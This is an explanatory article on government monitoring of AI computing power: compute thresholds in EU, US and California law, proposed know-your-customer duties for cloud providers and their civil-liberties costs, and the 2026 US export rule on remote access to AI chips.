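# Government monitoring of computing for AI safety, and the civil-liberties objections to it

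## What would governments monitor, and why computing?

Governments monitor computing by legally requiring someone to collect or report information about how people and organisations use powerful computers. For artificial intelligence (AI), such rules can require records of who rents large amounts of processing power, how much they use, where the chips are or what the machines are doing. Governments justify these rules on grounds of safety, which includes preventing severe accidents and misuse, and national security. The United States introduced such reporting duties by executive order in October 2023 and revoked them in January 2025. The European Union and California now have laws that place their heaviest duties on developers of AI models built with very large amounts of computing. Critics object that monitoring computers means monitoring people, because almost all private activity now passes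 through computers, and that such powers tend to grow.

Whether monitoring is acceptable depends largely on what the government collects. The number of chips a company rents and the patient records a hospital processes on rented chips are both information about computing, but few people would apply the same rule to both.

### How an AI model uses computing

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Nobody writes the weights by hand. In a training run, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text or other data while software adjusts the weights, over and over, so that the network's predictions improve. The adjustments consist of simple arithmetic, and each operation counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size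 of a training run is its total number of FLOP. (The similar-looking FLOPS means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Writers often confuse the two.)

The totals are so large that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips wired together in one data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Once training ends, each answer the model produces requires a much smaller computation called inference. But an older Amazon estimate put inference at 90% of the workload on its cloud service, so the machines that a government might want to watch for training runs spend most of their time serving ordinary users.

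Most AI developers rent some or all of their chips from a compute provider, a company that sells processing time over the internet. US rules call this service "infrastructure as a service". Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market outside China.

Three security techniques affect what a provider, or anyone working through it, can see. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Customers routinely encrypt their files in storage and on the way to the data centre. But an ordinary processor has to work on unscrambled data, and while it does, whoever controls the machine could in principle read that data.

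Confidential computing addresses that weakness in hardware. The processor runs a job in an isolated area and encrypts any data that moves from there to ordinary memory, using keys that stay inside the chip. The provider still owns and powers the machine and bills the customer, but its staff cannot read the data, code or model as long as the hardware has no exploitable flaw.

Attestation lets a distant party check what software a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the fingerprint with that key. Anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can confirm that the chip is genuine and the software is the expected version. The check does not reveal the data the software is processing.

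### The case for monitoring compute

Anyone who wants to oversee AI development has to choose what to monitor. A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and processing power (called "compute" in the policy literature). Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from institutions including universities, non-profits and the AI company OpenAI, argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to oversee.

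The paper's argument rests on four properties of computing. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, need permits and cooling plants, and use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Chips are excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two customers cannot use the same processing time at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free, and no authority can recall the copies. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of talent. Finally, very few firms make the chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML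 builds.

On this view, compute is worth monitoring because it tracks what models can do. The amount used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for more because capability rose with it. But the link is loose. Measured "scaling laws" predict a model's average error on its training task much better than they predict whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

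Governments regulate the harmful uses of most products, but Sastry and colleagues think that doing so for AI is necessary but not enough. A single copy of a finished model runs on little hardware, so if someone stole or published a model, a regulator could hardly find every copy. Even small-scale use can cause widespread harm, for example if a model helps one person design a pathogen and the design then spreads. Training, by contrast, happens on a large scale and involves few actors. They compare it to uranium enrichment, which inspectors have monitored for decades, though they concede that chips emit no radiation to detect at a border and that a model, unlike enriched uranium, can be posted online.

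They also warn that naive monitoring of workloads, the jobs that computers run, would be "potentially disastrous, posing serious risks to privacy and human rights". Economic, political, cultural and medical life all involve computers, so almost any disclosure about computing might expose something private. A regulator that gathered the leading companies' figures in one place would also create an unusually attractive target for spies. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, adds that "some things are better ungoverned" and tells readers that it is healthy to be suspicious of a paper with several OpenAI employees among its authors.

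Their main remedy is to exempt small-scale computing from monitoring. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Such a narrow scope protects ordinary users but misses some risks. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute used to train a large chatbot in 2023. Researchers used one chip and $200 to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model anyone could download, and monitoring large clusters would not have detected it.

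A further limit, which matters more for civil liberties, is that all four properties belong to the hardware. They make it plausible that a government could learn how many chips there are, who has them and where, but do much less to show that it could learn what the chips compute. At the level of the chip, a job is a stream of very low-level instructions. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. To learn that, a government would need the owner to monitor its customers and report on them.

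### Five levels of information

A monitor might learn five levels of information, ordered roughly from least to most revealing: identity, quantity, location, type of workload and content. For some people, though, a name alone is the sensitive part.

Identity is the person or organisation behind an account. If a lone researcher rents eight chips for a weekend, the provider records a name, an email address and a payment card, as any online shop would. The record shows only that this person rented AI hardware on those dates. That is harmless for most people, but less so for someone building tools to get round censorship in a country whose government can demand the provider's customer list.

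Quantity is how much compute the customer uses, usually measured in chip-hours. Providers already record this because they bill by it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, lists what providers' systems log for commercial reasons: chip types, hours used, how the chips are networked, power draw and network traffic. If a start-up went from 200 chips to 5,000 in a month, a rival who saw the log could infer that a new model was in training and estimate its cost. Some AI companies withhold such figures from most of their own employees.

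Location means where the chips are. The owner of the building knows this, the seller knows the delivery address, and a state can often work out the location from satellite images and power connections. A hospital that reported the address of its on-site AI servers would disclose where it processes patient data. The address reveals nothing about any patient, but it would be useful to a thief. The big providers say little about the sites and capacity of their data centres and spend heavily on guarding them.

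The type of workload is the kind of job being run, such as training a model, answering queries or simulating the weather. A provider can often identify it without looking inside the job. Answering queries from the public needs constant internet traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers, using signals such as power draw and network bandwidth, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The test conditions were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs. When training runs are rare, a classifier with 95% accuracy can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. If ten jobs in a thousand were training runs, and the classifier misjudged 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would correctly flag nine or ten training runs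 and wrongly flag about fifty other jobs.

At this level, a monitor can also begin to work out sensitive information without opening any files. If it knows that a customer is a hospital and that the hospital's machines have switched from running AI models to training them, it can conclude that the hospital is probably building a model from its patients' records.

Content consists of data, code, model weights, and the questions users type. The customer holds it, and the provider may be able to access it unless encryption or confidential computing prevents that. The hospital's content includes scans and diagnoses. The start-up's may account for most of the company's value, and the researcher's could include unpublished drafts and private questions to a chatbot. Disclosure is also hardest to undo at this level, because people can copy content without limit.

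### Who would be watching

The compute provider sees more in the normal course of business than the chip maker or the state does. It knows who every customer is, how much computing they use and where, and can infer the type of workload with some effort. Customers accept this as part of the service, but companies that rent chips also want assurance that the provider is not taking their intellectual property.

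A chip maker knows who bought its chips but little about what happens to them after the sale. Nvidia's H100 contains counters that track operations, memory accesses and power use, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari points out that software on the machine can access them through the chip's firmware. Whoever operates the chip can therefore read the figures and could tamper with them. To learn more, a manufacturer would have to design chips that send information back after the sale. Since the manufacturer also controls the keys on which attestation depends, such a design would give one private company a view across many countries and providers.

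A government can observe some things directly, such as the heat of an undeclared data centre in infrared images, but for nearly everything else it depends on records that it requires others to keep or hand over. A provider can close an account, but a government can combine every provider's records with its other files, and can prosecute. Requiring a provider to keep a log is therefore a smaller step than requiring it to send the same log to an agency. Sastry and colleagues imagine a still narrower arrangement in which the regulator receives a single bit showing whether the provider is compliant, though it is not yet known whether engineers can build this reliably.

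### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly exempted small users from these rules by setting a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty applies. In the US, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model might help someone design a biological weapon. The order also required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if fast networking linked its chips within one data centre. Of the five levels, the government collected identity, quantity and location.

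The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, which is still 10^25 FLOP in the law as amended to July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Above that figure, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also class a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP indicates which models count as general-purpose. Developers of these models must document the computing resources and energy they used and, with some exceptions for open-source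 models, give that record to the EU's AI Office if asked. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
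| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with a developer revenue test of $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the two state thresholds. The California start date comes from the accounting firm KPMG.

These thresholds are far beyond everyday computing. An H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves 30% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips need about 39 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than a year to reach 10^26. A single chip would need over a thousand years to reach 10^25. At the rental price Sastry and colleagues use, $5.60 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $52 million, which fits the European Commission's estimate of tens of millions,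 and 10^26 costs about ten times as much. Newer chips and prices will change these results, but not enough for a lone researcher to reach the thresholds. A hospital that adapts somebody else's model doesn't become a regulated developer in the EU unless the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

But more models cross the fixed thresholds each year. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) counted three or four models above 10^25. By May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 and three above that. The true numbers are probably higher, since Epoch has to estimate and the leading companies increasingly keep their training compute secret.

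All the thresholds now in force apply to the developer, and regulators rely on the developer's own figure for how much compute it used. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking that figure. These laws give no role to compute providers, which have the billing records. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given them one by requiring operators of computing clusters to know their customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

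## Should compute providers have to identify their customers?

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a business to verify who its customers are, and often to report suspicious ones. Banks have had such duties for decades. California's SB 1047 would have imposed one on operators of computing clusters, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed one for computing providers nationwide. A provider's billing records show how much computing each customer uses, but a payment can clear without anyone checking the name on the account.

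How much know-your-customer (KYC) rules intrude on private life depends mainly on how small a customer they cover. Checking only companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on AI chips would affect a handful of firms, most of them already well known, while checking anyone who rents a server would affect a large part of the internet.

### A check on the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out a narrow version of this requirement. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American providers were not required to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim advised against banning Chinese customers outright because they expected a ban to cost American providers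 business and push China towards its own suppliers. They also thought rented computing was easier to control than exported hardware, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but cannot recall a chip that has left the country.

The scheme would cover providers with enough advanced chips to train a leading model, and only those customers whose use crossed a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading chatbots of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute and because society may get better at handling the risks. Egan and Heim left open whether the duty should also cover large technology companies that train models on their own chips.

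Above the threshold, the provider would collect roughly what a bank collects from a corporate client. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company), the provider would record full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. It would check these details against official registries and ask what the computing was for.

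The provider estimates a customer's total FLOP by multiplying the chip-hours on the bill by the speed of the chips. Suppose the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer would reach the threshold after 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under twelve days on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Egan and Heim propose warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on the sixth and tenth days. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access.

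A provider that counts every billed hour at the chips' top speed overestimates how much computing went into a customer's model. Chips in a real training run achieve perhaps 30% of their top speed, and Egan and Heim note that experiments and refinements can bring a developer's total use to two to four times what the training itself takes. The provider could therefore flag a customer whose finished model took only about a tenth of the threshold. Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, though, because most use trivial amounts of computing and a few use enormous amounts. Anyone who needs thousands of networked chips also usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance.

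A provider would report a customer above the threshold to the government only if the customer also matched a "high-risk" profile defined by officials. Some of the suggested criteria are matters of record, such as appearing on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign organisations. Others concern associations: a director with a post at a research institution in a "country of concern", internet addresses in such a country, large flows of data to or from it, or funding of unclear origin. An innocent company could match several of these, and the paper sets out no procedure for contesting a report.

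Egan and Heim say that none of this requires access to customers' data or code. A provider can get the chip-hours from the bill, the type of cluster and the way its chips are networked from the customer's order, and the purpose from the customer's statement. The cluster type and networking tend to differ between training a model and answering queries. The provider would have all of this information even if confidential computing prevented it from seeing the data and code.

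The claim is right about content but understates what the provider would learn at the other levels. The provider would have to monitor continuously what a customer seems to be doing, looking for usage that did not fit the stated purpose and for traffic to particular countries. The purpose is also hard to confirm, as Egan and Heim concede, because training a model and running one both use a great deal of computing.

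A 2021 executive order had already told the Commerce Department to require identity checks from cloud providers. Egan and Heim thought it might also provide a legal basis for two tiers of checks, with light checks on all customers and full checks on those above the threshold. The checks on ordinary customers turned out to be the contentious part.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, was about hacking and did not mention AI training. Attackers abroad were renting American servers, using them to steal data or break into infrastructure, and moving on before investigators could obtain records from the provider. The order's main legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In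 October 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for reports whenever a foreigner used an American provider to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. It also extended the 2021 order's identity checks to foreign companies that resell American computing.

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is the single rule that the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January to carry out both orders. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls.

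The proposal would require every American provider of infrastructure as a service to run a customer identification program. The provider would collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) used to access or administer the account. It would then determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities, along with the identity of any foreigner who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers could choose their own method, as long as it gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have to offer a remedy to legitimate customers who failed the check, and keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

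The identity checks had no compute threshold. A free trial of a small server counted just as a 10,000-chip cluster did.

Under a separate duty to report AI training, a provider would have to tell the department who the customer was and that the training run existed. This duty would apply if the provider knew, or was aware of a high probability, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" might help with cyberattacks. The department planned to define "large" later by publishing technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold. The duty covered every foreign customer with a qualifying model, whereas Egan and Heim proposed that providers report only high-risk customers.

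The Secretary of Commerce would also gain the power to bar foreign customers or attach conditions to their accounts. The Secretary could use this power against particular people or companies with a pattern of using or reselling American servers for attacks. The Secretary could also use it against a whole country if a significant number of people there did so, which would affect customers who had done nothing wrong. The Secretary would first have to investigate, consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business.

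The department appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, and there is no sign of a formal withdrawal. The AI reporting requirement lost its legal basis when the White House revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The identity checks rest on Executive Order 13984, which seems to still be in force. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) that extended the hacking emergency in March still lists that order among the steps presidents have taken in response. The department could therefore probably revive the checks without a new order. A November 2026 export rule has its own know-your-customer component for suppliers and foreign data centres, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing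 Power* (2026).

### Finding the foreigners

The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers and exempted Americans from verification, but a provider cannot apply the exemption until it knows that a customer is American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and data-centre businesses, told the department that providers would have to check everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, examined which documents could prove that a customer is a "US person", generally a citizen or permanent resident. A driver's licence is not proof, because foreign visitors can obtain one, which leaves a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. The rule would therefore have given hosting companies a strong reason to ask Americans for their passports.

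The department answered that programs could be "risk-based". It also asked commenters whether the basic fields would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans. But the draft only listed factors to consider, such as the type of service and the customer base, and did not say how much checking would be enough. The coalition pointed out that a company facing penalties of up to $250,000 per violation would err on the side of demanding documents. It asked for safe harbours, meaning procedures that would count as compliance if a provider followed them. A final rule could have included some, such as letting providers of low-risk services rely on a customer's own declaration, though this would have made identification less accurate.

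Egan and Heim's full checks largely avoid the problem because they select customers by how much computing they use, which providers already measure. A provider can then check the few customers who cross the threshold, whatever their nationality.

### Which services count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined infrastructure as a service as any product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. This definition covered services that nobody uses to train AI models. According to BIS, it included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to readers so that pages load quickly; proxy services, which relay traffic so that a website receives the proxy's address instead of the user's; and domain name resolution, which converts a web address into the numerical address of a server.

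The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that customers don't run their own software on such services, so those services fall outside the department's definition. It argued that if merely storing or passing on a customer's code were enough, the rule would also cover email and cloud storage, and people would have to identify themselves to start a blog or share family photographs. The department excluded domain registration, but the film industry's trade body had argued in an earlier round of comments that the definition covered it, along with ordinary web hosting. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, while the coalition thought a census category with more than 17,000 companies was a better match.

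A high compute threshold would remove almost all of these services from the rule, and it is a good answer for anyone whose concern is advanced AI. Egan and Heim accept that it would miss some dangerous smaller models, but they think monitoring every model would produce too much information to be useful. But a high threshold would not serve the purpose of the 2021 order, because hackers rent small servers and identity checks that began at $50 million would find none of them. The department said it had chosen a broad definition to reach the services attackers use. The rule combined two aims, and the AI aim gives no reason to check small customers.

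Cost supports the same conclusion. The department expected each check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on a customer review, though these reviews are only loosely comparable because a bank may investigate a client's whole ownership and business. Even $39 is a lot to spend on someone taking a free trial, while $4,500 is trivial for a $50 million order.

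### Stored records and reports to the government

Providers already hold some of this information for billing, and the department believed that many collected all the required fields. Companies had told the department in 2021 that practices varied, but that they normally required an email address and a means of payment. The rule would therefore have required providers to collect less new information than critics sometimes implied, though they would have had to verify and keep considerably more.

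The Center for Democracy & Technology expected many providers to keep copies of identity documents to show auditors that they had checked them. For foreign customers, providers would also keep the IP address, date and time of every log-in, which can show roughly where a person was. These records would make hosting companies more attractive to the kind of attacker the Commerce Department wanted to stop. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also opposed the checks, and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) added that governments could order companies to hand over the files.

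Better drafting could reduce the risk. The department had already dropped national identification numbers as unnecessary and burdensome, and it asked about standards for deleting Americans' data. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that providers promptly destroy an American's documents after checking them, and keep fewer details about foreigners for a shorter time. Destroying Americans' documents would hardly hinder investigators. Shortening the period for foreigners is harder to justify, because the department chose two years so that investigators who suspected an account of hosting an attack could still find out who had rented it. A scheme limited to the largest customers would create far fewer files, though each would contain more. The home addresses and identity numbers of the people who run the leading AI companies would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

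Sending customer records to the government may also conflict with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act generally forbids companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It makes exceptions for consent and life-threatening emergencies. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the AI reports would have required such disclosures without any legal process, and that the general powers in IEEPA could not override a specific statute. The Global Network Initiative made the same objection and noted that the proposal did not explain how to reconcile the two. The Center accepted that the Act allowed the government to require companies to keep records. Congress could change the Act, so the objection is mainly to imposing such reports by executive order. Egan and Heim's high-risk reports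 would presumably face the same objection.

The draft was also vague about what would trigger a report. It counted spreading disinformation among the malicious uses, so the Center thought that almost any model able to generate text or images might qualify. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, believed that any model able to write computer code would qualify. They supported the identity checks and thought that a compute threshold, though imperfect, was probably the best way to decide which models were "large". But they asked why the department wanted to monitor training in particular, when cybercriminals had recently used Llama 2, an existing model. They advised it to delay the AI reports until allied countries had similar rules, since foreign developers might otherwise switch to providers outside the United States.

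Providers doubted that they could comply. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that providers cannot see what their customers run and lack the staff to judge what a model could do. Egan and Heim's proposal requires neither, because a provider can report how many chip-hours a customer bought without knowing anything about the model. A reporting duty based on a model's "potential capabilities" would push providers to inspect their customers' work or, as the coalition expected, to treat every foreign customer's AI model as reportable.

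### Anonymous hosting

Someone who publishes under a false name still needs a company to host their writing. If the host must verify its customers, it will hold a record linking the writer's real name to the publication, which a court, the police or a thief may later obtain. The Center for Democracy & Technology said this could expose journalists and dissidents, and the Global Network Initiative warned of harm to civil society organisations around the world. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to making everyone "get a license to use the Internet".

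The proposal would have been hardest on foreigners, including many of the people with the most to fear. A dissident whose government controls the local hosting companies has good reason to rent from an American one, which would have had to verify the dissident's identity. If the Secretary of Commerce had acted against the whole country, the dissident could have lost access.

The International Center for Law & Economics, in comments from the earlier round, took the opposite view of anonymous accounts. It argued that some customers use them to do harm and the provider may not be harmed itself, so public policy may have to correct the provider's incentives. The Center wanted the government to consider identity rules for business customers across a wider range of internet services. Its argument is a reason to make providers act against abuse, but it doesn't establish that identifying every customer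 would prevent enough abuse to justify what anonymous writers would lose.

As defenders of the rule can also point out, most people who rent a server pay by card and so are not anonymous to begin with. But the objection concerns the minority who take care to pay in other ways. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the rule would have required providers to record the address of any virtual-currency wallet used for payment.

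The objection that identifying customers would threaten anonymous hosting has very little force against a scheme that covers only orders worth tens of millions of dollars or more. No blog or newspaper needs 10^25 FLOP to publish, and a company placing an order of that size has already had to deal with the provider's sales staff.

### Would identification stop abuse?

Several critics shared the department's aim but doubted that KYC would achieve it. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded in September 2023 that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers and might cause friction with allies. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, likewise called the proposed solutions ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Determined users can lie about who they are or split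 their work among providers. Egan and Heim propose letting providers share information to detect this, using techniques that protect customers' privacy, though US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. The rule also would not have bound foreign providers or the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. Feldgoise and Dohmen acknowledged these gaps but still considered the identity checks an appropriate first step, because they could deter some attackers and help identify others.

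Under the proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the checks if it ran an approved program to deter abuse of its services. The Institute for Security and Technology saw potential in this in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), provided that the department specified the minimum contents, gave companies time to build their programs and followed due process before revoking an exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the draft exemption unworkable. The draft's warning signs included suspicious identity evidence, which a provider would see only if it was already collecting such evidence. A program that didn't collect names would also intrude on privacy, because the provider would have to look more closely at traffic and usage for signs of an attack.

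## How do export controls reach computing that is rented, not shipped?

The Commerce Department never finished its 2024 proposal to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. But on 19 November 2026 its export-control bureau, BIS, put into force a rule with a similar effect on data centres outside the United States. The rule uses export controls, which were designed for goods that cross borders. Data centres must now find out whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, or risk losing their supply of American AI chips.

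### How an export control works

An export control requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. US controls on items with both civilian and military uses rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Lawfare's *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls*, the purposes Congress set for the Act include limiting the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights.

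Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. BIS's control list classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 and servers containing them as 4A090. BIS also sorts destinations into groups, such as Country Group D:5, which contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It restricts particular end users, such as organisations on its Entity List, and end uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

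A seller knows what it is shipping and where, but usually has to rely on the buyer to learn the end use. Controls on end use therefore apply when the seller has "knowledge" of it, which under the regulations includes being aware that the end use is highly probable. BIS also describes "red flags", such as a buyer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for. A seller who notices one is supposed to resolve it before shipping.

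The controls still apply after an item leaves the United States. Sending a chip on from Singapore to China is a "reexport", and changing its user or its use within Singapore is a "transfer (in-country)". Either can require a licence from BIS, even if no American takes part.

### The gap for rented chips

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of an American chip installed lawfully in a data centre abroad. A customer in a restricted country rents its computing power remotely, so the chip never moves. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that such a service was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes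 the reasoning that the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

The advice became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China but left open the rental gap that Egan and Heim wanted to close. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips. Smugglers probably took some of them to China, but renting the chips to Chinese customers appeared to be legal.

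In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how much computing power many others could obtain. It also controlled the weights of advanced AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the guidance BIS issued at the same time. If a supplier's chips went to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies, the supplier was to treat this as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS did not formally rescind most of the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, as part of the new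 rule.

### Twelve million TPP

BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the dangers BIS named were faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance. The rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect before the public had commented. BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027.

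The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

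TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of each operation in bits

The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the TPP is the same. National Law Review uses the more exact figure of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s.

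TPP measures hardware speed, whereas the EU and California thresholds count the total operations in a training run. A company that rented 758 H100s and ran them at 30% of their top speed, the efficiency Sastry and colleagues assume, would take about 17 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. At the $5.60 per chip-hour used earlier, it would pay about $37 million a year. The limit is therefore low for a developer of leading models but far above what an individual or small business would rent. It is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have received without a licence under the Diffusion Rule.

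But the limit may not apply to each customer separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS has not made clear whether a data centre must add up the computing it provides to different restricted companies. If it must, 76 Chinese companies renting ten H100s each would put the centre over the limit, and the operator would have to identify even its small customers.

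### Whose use counts towards the limit

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as a single system, even if the links are only digital. The definition seems less likely to apply to a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, though that customer would find it harder to use all the chips for one training run.

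A Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the location of its ultimate parent also counts. Suppliers are supposed to ask who directly or indirectly controls the data centre's customers, as well as who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive reading of "ultimate parent". BIS said that companies might otherwise escape the limit through restructurings or spin-offs.

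The limit also covers computing used on behalf of a restricted company that rents no chips itself. Suppose a Japanese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese retailer. BIS counts this as access "for" the retailer, and it also counts supplying a model to a restricted company as access "for" that company. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects that operators will need information about their customers' own customers, and that some will have to rewrite contracts to get it. Read literally, the wording could apply to a foreign developer that sells a Chinese firm access to a chatbot.

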